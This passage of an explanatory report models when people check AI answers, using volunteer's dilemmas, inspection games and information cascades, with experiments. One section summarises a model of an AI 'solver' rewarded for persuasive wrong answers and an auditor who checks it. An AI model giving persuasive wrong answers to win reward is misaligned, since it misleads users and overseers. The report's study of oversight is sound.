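If findings travel only between people who know each other, the total cost of checking can depend heavily on who checks. Suppose one of the 50 analysts knows all the others, the other 49 don't know each other, and a finding reaches only the checker's direct contacts. If the well-connected analyst checks, everybody learns the truth at a total cost of 2. In another equilibrium, the other 49 check and the well-connected analyst relies on them, at a total cost of 98. Each of the 49 has good reason to check because their only contact isn't checking.

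Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) prove in *Public goods in networks* that every network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and the others free-ride, and that many networks have only equilibria of this kind. This division of labour benefits the group when the contributors are together linked to many people, as in the first case above.

They also find that a new link can do harm. Suppose the 50 analysts form two separate clusters, each with one central analyst who knows 24 others. In the lowest-cost equilibrium, only the two central analysts check, at a total cost of 4. If those two begin to exchange findings, one of them can stop checking and rely on the other, but the 24 people who relied on the one who stopped must then check for themselves. The lowest-cost equilibrium now takes 25 checks and costs 50. This happens only because analysts share what they found themselves and don't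 pass on what others found. If the central analyst who stopped checking passed on the other's findings, one check would be enough for all 50.

In those examples the links are fixed. Galeotti and Goyal (2010), in *The Law of the Few*, let people choose both how much information to collect and whom to connect to. They wanted to explain why, in many groups, most people get most of their information from a small minority who don't differ much from everybody else. They show that this pattern arises even when everyone is identical. If an analyst could pay 0.5 to receive a colleague's findings, 49 of the analysts would pay to hear from one known checker, and none of the 49 would have any reason to spend 2 on a check. The one checker would keep checking, because nobody else is producing findings.

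Links of this kind avoid the uncertainty in Diekmann's game because people connect to someone they know collects information. Users of an AI answer seldom know who else has received it, let alone who has checked it.

### When one person's checking encourages another's

All these models treat one person's check as a substitute for another's. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, instead assume that checking is more productive for people whose contacts also check. In their model, each person's effort equals a basic amount plus a fraction of the average effort of the people they pay attention to. If that fraction is one half, everyone ends up checking twice as much as they would without others' influence. More influence between people therefore increases checking, whereas a new link in Bramoullé and Kranton's networks weakens the incentive to contribute.

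Bos and Bosi also conclude that people in central positions check more. Their equations don't support this, because they scale each person's attention to add up to the same total, which makes everyone's effort equal. The conclusion would hold only if some people responded to their contacts more strongly than others. Bos and Bosi assume that widespread and unreliable AI content makes checking less rewarding, so worse AI leads to less checking in their model. In the analysts' case, a higher error rate makes a check more valuable.

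The right assumption depends on the claim. One look at the ledger settles whether the supplier has overdue debts, and a second look adds nothing. A scientific paper may need one person to test the statistics and another to rerun the code, and neither result is much use if the other part is wrong.

Free information can also encourage people to buy more when each piece of evidence is weak. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) argues that a promise of free information reduces what people buy only if they start out thinking both possibilities equally likely. People who already lean one way should buy more, and the paper's laboratory results broadly agree. For example, an analyst who is 90% sure that a supplier is sound might be able to buy a clue that is right 80% of the time. One bad clue lowers the analyst's confidence only to 69%, which isn't low enough to drop the supplier, so the clue has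 no value by itself. Two bad clues lower it to 36%, so if a second clue will arrive for free, the first may be worth buying.

### What people do in experiments

Diekmann's game predicts that in larger groups each member is less likely to volunteer and the group is more likely to have no volunteer. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested both predictions in groups of two to twelve people who played the game 20 times. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but contrary to the second prediction, those groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer.

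Goeree and colleagues explain the difference by adding random variation to people's choices. This variation matters because the equilibrium has so few checkers, an average of 1.6 among 100 analysts. If 5% of analysts check out of habit or by mistake, then even if everybody else stops checking, the chance that none of the 100 checks is 0.6% and the residual error is 0.06%.

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, ran the game with 648 people in much larger groups. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others. Each person played once. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share predicted by the formula for *p*.

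| Group size | Volunteered at 5 euros | Predicted | Volunteered at 8 euros | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

In the largest groups, about a fifth of the members volunteered, while the theory predicts fewer than one in a hundred. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, compared with only 67% of the groups of three when volunteering cost less and 41% when it cost more. The exact shares in the largest groups are uncertain because there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, but they are too far from the prediction to be due to chance.

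In the largest high-cost group, roughly 17 people each gave up 8 euros to secure something that any one of them could have provided, so all but one of them wasted their money in that sense. Their group still earned about four times as much as it would have in the mixed equilibrium, where members volunteer so rarely that often nobody provides the good.

People might do better if they could wait to see whether somebody else acts. Kopányi-Peuker describes an earlier experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes, and the round ended as soon as one member invested. About 84% of the groups succeeded, roughly two thirds of them in the last moments.

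A field experiment comes closer to the checking of claims. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired workers on an online platform to rate 30 user comments for sentiment and hate speech. They then asked for one volunteer per team to rate another 30 so that they could judge the quality of the data. If anyone volunteered, every team member received a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members, and a second experiment with 2,733 participants gave similar figures.

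The workers responded to the chance to free-ride but not to the size of their team, even though 93% could recall the size afterwards. When the bonus depended only on their own work, 68% agreed to continue, compared with 27% when there was no bonus. In a team of 300, more than 150 people offered to do a job that needed only one.

Hillenbrand and colleagues also asked workers how likely it was that a teammate would volunteer. Workers who thought this more likely volunteered more, by about half a percentage point for each extra percentage point of probability, although the theory predicts they would volunteer less. This looks like the mutual encouragement that Bos and Bosi assume. But the experiment didn't control what people believed, and people who are willing to volunteer may expect the same of others.

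In a further experiment, Hillenbrand and colleagues told some workers that nobody would use the additional ratings. Among these workers, volunteering fell from 72% in teams of three to 55% in teams of 30. When the ratings had a use, the difference between team sizes was too small to distinguish from chance. People who check a claim that matters to others may therefore behave less strategically than the analysts in the model. However, the workers were offering to do a familiar task for an employer who had asked for help, whereas nobody asks a chatbot's users to check its answers for other users.

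Some people want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues gave all but one member of each group 10 dollars and let anyone give up 1 or 4 dollars so that the unlucky member would get most of 10 dollars too. Members had 30 seconds to decide, and only the first volunteer paid. Someone who cared only that the person got help would wait until the last moment, hoping another member would pay first. Between 15% and 36% volunteered immediately, depending on the cost and on whether the others would learn who had paid. If even 15% of the 50 analysts felt this way about checking, the chance that none would check is about 0.03%. But helping an unlucky person in the same room is probably more satisfying than looking up a supplier's debts for strangers.

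Free-riding was easier in the asset market of Halim and colleagues. When participants could see the draws their network neighbours had bought, they relied on those and bought fewer themselves. With sharing, prices reflected the available information better, but less information was available.

Experience may explain part of the difference between these results. Free-riding reduced individual effort in the experiments of Goeree and colleagues and of Halim and colleagues, in which people played many rounds. Effort depended little on group size in the single decisions that Kopányi-Peuker and Hillenbrand and colleagues studied. But experience can't be the whole explanation, because Bergstrom and colleagues' participants played thirteen rounds and a sizeable minority still volunteered at once. People who use an AI system every day have many chances to learn that skipping a check usually does them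 no harm. But unlike laboratory participants, they don't find out after each round whether anybody checked.

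## What happens when the producer of claims reacts to being checked?

In the volunteer's dilemma, the AI system is wrong 10% of the time whatever the analysts do. But some producers of claims take more care when they expect to be checked. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*, in which one player may cut corners and another decides whether to spend resources on checking. The theory grew out of arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

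### How often the producer cheats and the user checks

Suppose one analyst buys a report on the supplier from a research firm. The firm can look up the supplier's debts, or it can guess and save *g* = 5. For simplicity, assume the report is wrong whenever the firm guesses and right otherwise. The analyst can rely on the report or pay *c* = 2 to check it. Catching a wrong report saves the analyst *L* = 100 and costs the firm *P* = 25 in refunds and lost business. Neither side knows in advance what the other will do.

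If the firm were always careful, the analyst would stop checking, and the firm would then do better to cut corners. But if the firm always cut corners, the analyst would always check, and the firm would then do better to be careful. So the only equilibrium is mixed, with the firm cutting corners some of the time and the analyst checking some of the time.

If the analyst checks with probability *p*, a firm that cuts corners gains 5 and expects to lose 25*p*. These are equal when *p* is *g*/*P*, or 20%. If the firm cuts corners with probability *e*, a check costs the analyst 2 and saves 100*e* on average. These are equal when *e* is *c*/*L*, or 2%. In equilibrium, the firm cuts corners on 2% of reports and the analyst checks 20% of them. (This requires that *P* is larger than *g* and *L* is larger than *c*. Otherwise the firm always cuts corners.)

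The firm's gain and penalty determine how often the analyst checks, and the analyst's cost and loss determine how often the firm cheats.

### Why a heavier penalty might not reduce cheating

Suppose the penalty had been only 6. The analyst would then have to check 5/6 of the reports, or 83%, to keep the firm indifferent between cutting corners and not. Raising the penalty from 6 to 25 cuts the rate of checking from 83% to 20%, and the firm still cuts corners 2% of the time. The same number of bad reports arrive but fewer get checked, so the analyst relies on more wrong ones, and the residual error rises from 0.33% to 1.6%. The analyst is no worse off, because the savings on checks equal the extra losses, and the expected total cost is 2 in both cases.

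Political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) makes this argument about crime in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. When someone decides whether to stay at home because it may rain, the chance of rain doesn't depend on what people do. But someone deciding whether to speed has to consider that the police also respond to incentives. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating the police like the weather. If the police respond rationally, a heavier fine for speeding changes how often they patrol and leaves the amount of speeding the same.

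Lowering the cost of checking does reduce cheating in this game. If the analyst's cost falls from 2 to 1, the firm can get away with cheating on only 1% of reports, and the analyst still checks 20% of them.

One early objection came from William Bianco, who argued in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990) that the model should have the parties meet repeatedly, because real ones usually do. A research firm that hopes to sell the analyst another report next month has more to lose than this month's refund.

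### What people do in inspection experiments

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the paradox on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Some could then steal from each other, and the rest were inspectors, each watching one potential thief. A theft gave the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in the other 15. Some sessions began with the low punishment and the others with the high one.

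The theory predicts that people steal half the time under both punishments, because an inspection costs half of what a successful one earns. The table compares the predictions with the range covering the middle half of the rounds in each group of sessions.

| | Predicted | Sessions starting with low punishment | Sessions starting with high punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
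| Theft, high punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Heavier punishment reduced inspection, as Tsebelis argued, but by much less than the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, it also reduced theft, and this effect was larger than the effect on inspection.

The two departures are related. Under the low punishment, inspectors inspected only about half the time, so a thief gained 5 and faced an expected loss of about 3. Under the high punishment, they inspected about 40% of the time, and the expected loss was about 10. Stealing was profitable only under the low punishment because inspectors had adjusted too little to the size of the punishment. Inspectors also passed up money under the low punishment, since theft was around 60% and an inspection that cost 5 earned 6 on average.

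Rauhut and Junker compared these results with computer simulations of people who learn from experience. The behaviour of simulated players who made no mistakes fluctuated around the theoretical prediction. Simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance behaved much like the participants. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. The simulations can't rule out other explanations, since Rauhut and Junker chose the form of the randomness, which pulls every rate towards 50%. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) analysed an experiment with the same design and number of participants and found that people learn only slowly in these games.

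Theory also predicts that paying inspectors more will reduce crime without changing how often they inspect. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this on 200 people and found less theft but also more inspection. People evidently respond to their own incentives as well as the other side's.

Fines and bonuses change how much cheating it takes to make inspection worthwhile if the inspector collects the fine or pays the bonus. A fine makes catching a cheat more rewarding, so less cheating is enough to justify inspection. A bonus for good work makes inspecting honest people more expensive, so more cheating is needed. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) confirmed experimentally that fines deter cheating. *Bankers, beware*, their briefing on the research, reports that bonuses didn't make employees work harder and that the joint earnings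 of employers and workers were 19% higher with fines. Employers received all of that gain, and workers earned less than without fines.

Bonuses worked better when the same pair met repeatedly and the employer could decide freely when to give them. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015), an employee chose whether to work or shirk and an employer chose whether to inspect. For a single round, theory predicts that inspection and shirking each happen 75% of the time. In the experiment, employers inspected 70% of the time and employees shirked 46% of the time. When employers could also respond to an inspection, shirking fell to 29%, whether they could punish or reward. It fell to 15% when they could reward without having inspected.

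That last result may not carry over to claims. The employers in the experiment could see from their own earnings whether the employee had worked, even without inspecting. An analyst who relies on a report without checking it may not learn for months whether it was right, and until then can't know whether the firm deserves a reward.

### Many users and one producer

Suppose now that the research firm sells the same report to many analysts, who share what they find, and that a single check by any of them is enough to catch the firm. The firm then cares only about the chance that at least one analyst checks, which must still be *g*/*P*, or 20% when the penalty is 25.

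The chance that nobody checks is therefore 80%. In a large group, this is also very nearly the chance that none of an analyst's colleagues checks, which is the only case in which the analyst's own check is useful. So a check is worth *eL* × 80% to the analyst, and the firm must cut corners more often than before to make the check worth its cost:

*e* = *c* / (*L*(1 − *g*/*P*)).

When the penalty is 25, the firm cuts corners on 2.5% of reports. When the penalty is 6, somebody checks 5/6 of the time, so an analyst's own check is useful only one time in six and the firm cuts corners on 12% of reports. In a smaller group, 1 − *g*/*P* is raised to the power (*N* − 1)/*N*, which gives the figures in the table.

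| Analysts | Wrong reports, penalty 25 | Wrong reports, penalty 6 | Residual error, penalty 25 | Residual error, penalty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 4.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 11.6% | 2.0% | 1.9% |

When the error rate is fixed, a larger group is more likely to leave a claim unchecked. When the firm reacts to being checked, the chance that somebody checks is the same for any group size, because if it fell, the firm would cut corners more and checking would become worthwhile again. Free-riding instead increases the number of wrong reports.

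In a large group, heavier penalties now reduce cheating from 12% of reports to 2.5%. The analysts are no better off, because each still expects to lose 2. The residual error is about 2% with either penalty, since the analysts catch most of the extra wrong reports under the light one. The benefit goes to readers outside the group, such as a journalist who quotes the report without hearing what the analysts found. That journalist relies on a wrong claim 12% of the time under the light penalty and 2.5% under the heavy one.

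If the analysts share nothing, each has to rely on their own checks, and the firm can cut corners on only 2% of reports. The penalty may also depend on the number of users. If all 50 analysts demand their money back when one of them finds an error, a penalty of 6 per analyst becomes 300. The firm then cuts corners on barely more than 2% of reports, although the chance that anybody checks is only about 1.7%.

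These figures combine two theories that only loosely predict how people behave in laboratory experiments. The experiments suggest that real producers would respond directly to a heavier penalty and that more users would check than the theory predicts, so the error rates above are probably too high.

### Announcing the checks in advance

The analyst does much better by announcing a checking rate and sticking to it. If the analyst promises to check a random 21% of reports, the firm would gain 5 by cutting corners but expect to lose 5.25, so it takes care every time. The analyst spends an average of 0.42 per report and loses nothing to errors, compared with an expected loss of 2 in the original game. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) credits Michael Maschler with the idea and describes a "roulette wheel" that decides when to inspect,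 with a probability that the other side can verify.

The analyst checks at almost the same rate as without the announcement, but can no longer respond to the firm's good behaviour by checking less. The promise is hard to keep because once the firm has stopped cheating, the checks never find anything, and an analyst who could skip them unnoticed would be tempted to save the money. If the firm expects this, it starts cutting corners again.

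Von Stengel studies an inspector who has only a few inspections to spread over a longer period. For example, suppose a client can check only one of three weekly reports, and the writer sees when the client uses the check. A writer who is caught loses as much as one successful shortcut gains, and the contract ends. The client should check the first report with probability 1/4. If the check is still unused, the client should check the second with probability 1/3 and the third for certain. If the client commits to this schedule, the writer is careful until the check is used and then cuts corners every week. The client gets 0.75 bad reports on average, instead of the three it would get with no checks.

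A penalty helps an inspector who can commit to a checking rate. With a penalty of 6, the analyst would have to check a little more than 83% of the reports, at a cost of about 1.7 per report. Raising the penalty to 25 removes most of that cost. Commitment also solves the free-riding problem, because one analyst who reliably checks 21% of the reports protects the whole group of 50.

Committing in advance to how much to check has a disadvantage when a check can still prevent the harm. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, compare an enforcer who commits first with one who waits to see how much cheating there is and adjusts. When users of AI answers check before they act, they prevent the loss as well as deter the producer. An analyst who has promised to check one report in five at random might have to ignore warning signs in a report that wasn't selected.

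### When cheaper checks lead a producer to publish less

The research firm could only be honest or cut corners. Many producers also decide how much evidence to publish, and they may publish less when checking is easier for their audience. Lukyanov and Safaryan built their model to study this response, though it appeared earlier in this report for its results on how sharing affects an audience. In the model, the producer can pay for a public test of its claim, and a more informative test costs more.

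Suppose a vendor's software tool has a 20% chance of being good. Adopting a bad tool or rejecting a good one costs a buyer 1, so buyers adopt only if they think the tool is at least 50% likely to be good. The vendor wants as many buyers as possible to adopt. Each buyer sees the vendor's test result and can then pay to find out whether the tool is good. The cost of finding out is spread evenly across buyers between 0 and 0.83.

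With one set of testing costs that fits the model, the vendor's best choice is a test that every good tool and a quarter of bad ones pass. A tool then passes 40% of the time, and one that passes has an even chance of being good. At even odds, learning the truth is worth 0.5 to a buyer, so 60% of buyers check. Half of those find that the tool is bad, and the remaining 70% of buyers adopt it. Because the tool passes only 40% of the time, the vendor expects 28% of buyers to adopt. The test costs the equivalent of 15 percentage points of adoption, so the net gain is 13 points.

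Now suppose checking costs buyers less, between 0 and 0.5. Every buyer then checks a tool that passes the test, and only half adopt it. The vendor expects 20% of buyers to adopt, which is worth 20 to it, and the test costs 15, so it gains 5. If it publishes nothing, buyers start from a 20% chance that the tool is good, and knowing the truth is worth 0.2 to them. So 40% of them check, a fifth of those find that the tool is good, and 8% of buyers adopt it. The vendor then gains 8 without paying for a test, so it drops the test.

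Buyers now check 40% of the time, up from 24%, but they make the wrong decision 12% of the time, up from 8%. Their average loss, including what they spend on checks, rises from 0.14 to 0.16, and the vendor is worse off too. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that every type of buyer can suffer a similar loss when buyers differ slightly in how sure they need to be.

The result depends on the test being expensive. If publishing evidence were free, the same fall in the cost of checking would lead the vendor to run a stricter test, and a tool that passed would be good 71% of the time instead of 50%. Sometimes a vendor gains by publishing less, because buyers who hear bad news check for themselves and a few find that the tool is good. Lukyanov and Safaryan find cases in which cheaper checks reduce what the vendor publishes, while a little more sharing among buyers increases it.

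The research firm's reports improved when checks became cheaper because the firm's only response was to cheat less. The vendor never lies about its test, but buyers are worse off because they lose a free public signal that their own checks don't fully replace.

### Fake news and the people who pass it on

In *Misinformation in Social Media* (Cisternas and Vásquez, 2022), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, producers of fake news have a different incentive. They earn money from views, so they make more fake stories when more people share without checking. The study models a platform where users see stories that may be false. A user can ignore a story, share it unchecked, or pay to check it and share it only if it's true. Everyone likes sharing true stories and dislikes sharing false ones, though some mind much more than others.

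Every story in the model is different, so nobody can reuse another person's finding. Users still benefit from each other's checks because checkers don't pass on false stories, which makes the average story in circulation more reliable.

This can lead to two very different outcomes on the same platform. Suppose that 65% of new stories are false, that sharing a true story is worth 1, and that checking one takes effort worth 0.4. Checking is then worthwhile only if at least 40% of the stories in circulation are true. If nobody checks, only 35% are true, so nobody has a reason to start. If 70% of users check and the rest share unchecked, the false share drops to about 55%, and checking is worthwhile. Either pattern can persist, depending on how much users mind sharing something false.

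In the pattern with more checking, people also share more stories unchecked, because sharing is safer when others have removed some of the false ones. Producers respond by making more fake stories. Even so, Cisternas and Vásquez show that users are better off when many people check, so the number of fake stories produced can be a misleading measure of how well users are doing. They also find that when people do check, they check less than would be best for users as a whole, because each ignores the benefit to everyone who sees the stories later.

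Lowering the cost of checking helps users when many of them already check. But in another, in-between equilibrium, it raises the false share, which has to be at the level where checking a story and ignoring it are equally good. That level is 60% at a cost of 0.4 and 70% at a cost of 0.3. In the inspection game, by contrast, a lower cost reduces errors, because the analyst gains from a check when the claim is wrong, while these users gain when the story is true and they can share it. The in-between equilibrium is probably fragile, since a slight increase in checking would lower the false share and make checking more attractive.

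Cisternas and Vásquez consider two other measures. A filter that removes some fake stories before anyone sees them leads users to check less, but the stories that get through are more reliable on balance. Labelling stories that users have verified as true raises the proportion of false stories among the unlabelled ones, so people less often share those without checking. When many people check, users are worse off on the unlabelled stories, although the model leaves out the benefits of the labels.

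### Which producers react?

These games apply to producers whose error rates would change if they learned that checking had become more or less common, such as the research firm or a content farm that earns money from views.

A person who passes on AI output also fits the model. In the *Lacey* case, the AI tools invented citations by accident, but the lawyers chose whether to check them before filing. The time they saved by not checking is their *g*, and the sanction is a form of *P*, which courts and liability rules can set. If judges relied on heavy fines to keep lawyers honest and so looked up fewer citations, the paradox would predict no fall in the number of bad filings. The experiments give some reason to expect a fall anyway.

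An AI model already in use usually can't tell whether analysts are checking its claims, so it doesn't become careless when they stop. Its mistakes are closer to Tsebelis's rain than to his speeding driver. For a user deciding today whether to check an answer, the error rate is fixed, so the volunteer's dilemma is the better guide.

The model's developer can react over a longer period. It decides how much to spend on accuracy and has less reason to spend if customers never notice errors. Its choice affects the error rate across millions of answers, but it usually can't choose which answers will be wrong.

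Training can also make a model respond to checks without reasoning about them. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a "solver" that writes answers and an "auditor" that decides whether to have them examined. They assume that ordinary training gives the solver extra reward for persuasive wrong answers. The equilibrium has the same form as the research firm's, with an auditing rate equal to the solver's extra reward divided by what it loses when an audit goes against it. A heavier penalty therefore leads to less auditing.

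At equilibrium, the rate of wrong answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, including any penalty for false alarms. If the auditor loses 2 for each audit, gains 100 for each catch and isn't penalized for false alarms, 2% of answers are wrong. A false-alarm penalty of 5 raises the rate to 6.7%, because auditing is then worthwhile only when errors are more common. Agarwal and colleagues note that training generally won't settle at this equilibrium, so they propose adjusting the rewards as the two models change.

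## What happens when each user sees what earlier users accepted?

In the volunteer's dilemma, all the analysts decide at the same time. Often, though, people act one after another, and each can see what earlier people did but not why. An analyst who opens a shared list of approved suppliers can see that two colleagues accepted the AI system's answer, but not whether either of them checked it.

Suppose 50 analysts get an AI answer that a supplier is financially sound, and that answers of this kind are wrong half the time. Accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. Before deciding, each analyst gets a free private clue, such as how the supplier's staff sounded on the phone. The clue is right 70% of the time. The analysts decide in turn, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the clues behind them.

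### When two acceptances are enough

Ruth decides first and follows her clue. Sam goes second and can work out Ruth's clue from what she did. If she accepted and his clue is good, he accepts too. If his clue is bad, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Lena goes third and sees two acceptances. She knows that Ruth's clue was good and that Sam's probably was, so before considering her own clue, she puts the chance that the answer is right at 75%. If her own clue is bad, the chance falls to 57%, so she still accepts. The fourth analyst knows that Lena would have accepted whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her decision and faces the same choice she did. He accepts too, as does everyone after him.

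This is an *information cascade*, a run of people who follow earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests. Two 1992 papers introduced the idea, one by Abhijit Banerjee and one by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work that followed. In the example, a cascade starts as soon as the numbers of acceptances and rejections differ by two. This happens within two decisions 79% of the time and within four 96%.

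One cascade in four ends in the wrong decision, which is only slightly better than the 30% error rate of analysts who see nobody else's choices. Most of the analysts' clues never become public. If the analysts could see each other's clues instead of each other's decisions, the majority of 50 clues would point the right way more than 99% of the time.

Users can therefore learn very little from the number of acceptances. After 50 acceptances, the answer still has a 75% chance of being right. Someone who mistook ten acceptances for ten good clues would put the chance of an error at about 1 in 4,800, when it is 1 in 4. Chains of copied references can mislead readers in the same way.

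Banerjee's model explains why people copy exact details. People in the model look for the one correct point on a line and get no reward for coming close. An earlier person's choice might be exactly right, while a point slightly to one side of it almost certainly isn't, so they do better to copy the choice exactly. Similarly, an analyst who sees a colleague quote a debt of 41,300 dollars has no reason to write 41,500.

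Better public information can make the outcome worse. Suppose AI answers of this kind are right 72% of the time instead of half the time. A bad clue now lowers the chance that an answer is right to only 52%, so even Ruth ignores hers. Everyone accepts, and they are right 72% of the time, compared with 75% when the AI was right half the time. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, better public information tends to make people disregard their own evidence sooner, so later people lose the benefit of that evidence. The Talmud says that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in order from the most junior to the most senior, which kept the juniors from following their seniors.

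### Do cascades last?

In theory, a cascade is easy to break because so little evidence supports it. If someone publishes one bad clue, no stronger than an analyst's own, the chance that the answer is right falls from 75% to 57%. The next analyst with a bad clue then puts that chance at 36% and rejects the answer.

In the laboratory, cascades break even without such news. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007), Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues had people make long sequences of decisions under conditions where theory predicts severe cascades. The cascades collapsed soon after they formed, and new ones replaced them. When a new cascade went the other way, it usually switched from the wrong answer to the right one. The researchers found strong evidence that people give their private information too much weight. A broader 2010 analysis by Georg Weizsäcker, cited in *Learning Through Imitation*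 (2026), also found that people follow their own information more often than is best for them.

This mistake helps everyone else. If Lena has a bad clue and rejects the answer after two acceptances, she is right 43% of the time instead of 57%, but the analysts after her learn what her clue was. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the same point about overconfident people, whose decisions reveal evidence that a more careful reasoner's would not. Groups in the volunteer's dilemma experiments also did better than the theory predicted, because some people contributed when it wasn't in their own interest.

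The pattern isn't universal. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information.

AI agents may also be worse than people at escaping a cascade. In a 2006 experiment called Music Lab, people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets, most of which displayed how often others had downloaded each song. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, compared these data with the choices of 13 language models given the songs' titles and lyrics. Of the 16 human markets with visible counts, 15 corrected themselves, with later downloads matching the songs' appeal to independent listeners better than earlier ones did. For the models, the change in this match varied in direction and averaged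 about zero when the songs appeared in order of popularity. Hashemi and colleagues caution that the two designs differ in several ways, which may explain the contrast. Taste in songs also has no right answer, whereas a question about a supplier's debts does.

A more serious limit on the laboratory results is that participants usually get their private clue for free. Someone who asks an AI system about an unfamiliar supplier may have only the answer itself, and so no private clue to give too much weight to. If getting a clue takes even a little time or money, Sam shouldn't get one after Ruth accepts. A bad clue would only bring him to even odds, where accepting is as good as rejecting, so it couldn't improve his decision. Only Ruth would then get a clue, and 49 people would rely on it even though such clues are wrong 30% of the time.

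### Two reasons to pay for a check

Even if one piece of public evidence can break a cascade, someone has to produce it. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2026) adds this choice to the sequence by letting each person pay for a check after getting a free clue. Everybody sees the check and its result. The check can prove only one thing, so in the analysts' case, finding an overdue debt proves that the AI answer is wrong, but finding none leaves the question open.

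In one of their examples, a search finds an existing debt half the time. A right decision is worth 1, the search costs 0.7, and whoever proves the answer wrong gets a reward of 2, which might be a bonus or professional credit. The table lists what a search is worth to analysts with different degrees of doubt.

| Analyst's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong | Gain from a better decision | Expected reward | Total | Worth 0.7? |
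|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | No |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 65% | 0.025 | 0.65 | 0.675 | No |
| 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |

An analyst who thinks an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong would decide correctly half the time without a search and 75% of the time with one. An analyst who is 80% sure the answer is wrong will reject it anyway, and an empty search would lower that figure only to 67%. The search can't change the decision, so the only reason to make it is the reward. For analysts who are around 65% sure the answer is wrong, neither better accuracy nor the reward is enough to justify a search. With these numbers, analysts search if they put the chance of an error between 47% and 60% or above 70%.

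An analyst who is nearly sure that the answer is right has little reason to search, even with the reward. Without the reward, a search would be worth at most 0.25 to anyone, and nobody would search.

### Why an empty search can increase suspicion

Suppose earlier decisions lead everyone to put the chance of an error at 60%. An analyst who then gets a bad clue raises that estimate to 78% and searches for the error to earn the reward. An analyst who gets a good clue lowers it to 39% and doesn't search. Anyone who sees a search therefore knows that the searcher had a bad clue, and raises their own estimate from 60% to 78%. If the search finds nothing, their estimate falls only to 64%, which is still higher than before the search.

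This happens because people learn more from the decision to search than from the empty result. Cheredina and Lukyanov show that the effect requires a fairly weak search. If clues are right 70% of the time, the search must miss more than 43% of real debts. The effect also requires that only people with bad clues search. If everyone searched regardless of their clue, and nobody could infer the clue from the searcher's later decision, an empty search would lower the estimate from 60% to 43%.

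The effect disappears if nobody else sees the searches, as is usual with AI answers.

### Why the checks stop

At the start, the answer was equally likely to be right or wrong. If Ruth then accepts it without searching, the others put the chance of an error at 30%. With a bad clue, Sam would raise that to 50% and search. But he has a good clue, so he accepts too, and the estimate falls to 16%.

Lena's clue is bad, which brings her back to 30%, but a search is worth only 0.45 to her, so she accepts without searching. Anyone in her place would do the same whatever their clue, so nobody learns anything from her decision or from any later one. The estimate stays at 16% and nobody ever searches. If the answer is wrong, there is a 9% chance that Ruth's and Sam's clues both mislead them, and the false belief is then permanent.

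Cheredina and Lukyanov prove that whenever every check has a positive cost, only finitely many checks take place. If the answer is wrong, each search has the same chance of proving it, and if that chance is one in two, there are at most two searches on average. If the answer is right, every search fails to find an error, and users' doubt eventually falls so low that nobody checks. Doubt can fall just as low when the answer is wrong, and for some parameter values a single empty search ends all checking.

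The result holds only if searching takes every analyst at least some minimum effort. If some analysts can search with no effort, they never stop, and one of them eventually finds the debt. The lowest effort required of anyone in the group also determines whether a large audience catches nearly every error when everyone acts at once.

A reward keeps checks going for longer, but its effect depends on what it is paid for. If a search raised a false alarm 40% of the time and the analyst collected the reward of 2 for any alarm, true or false, even an analyst certain that the answer is right would expect to earn 0.8 from searching. The checks would continue, but many of their findings would be false alarms.

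### Why cheap copying can leave everyone where they started

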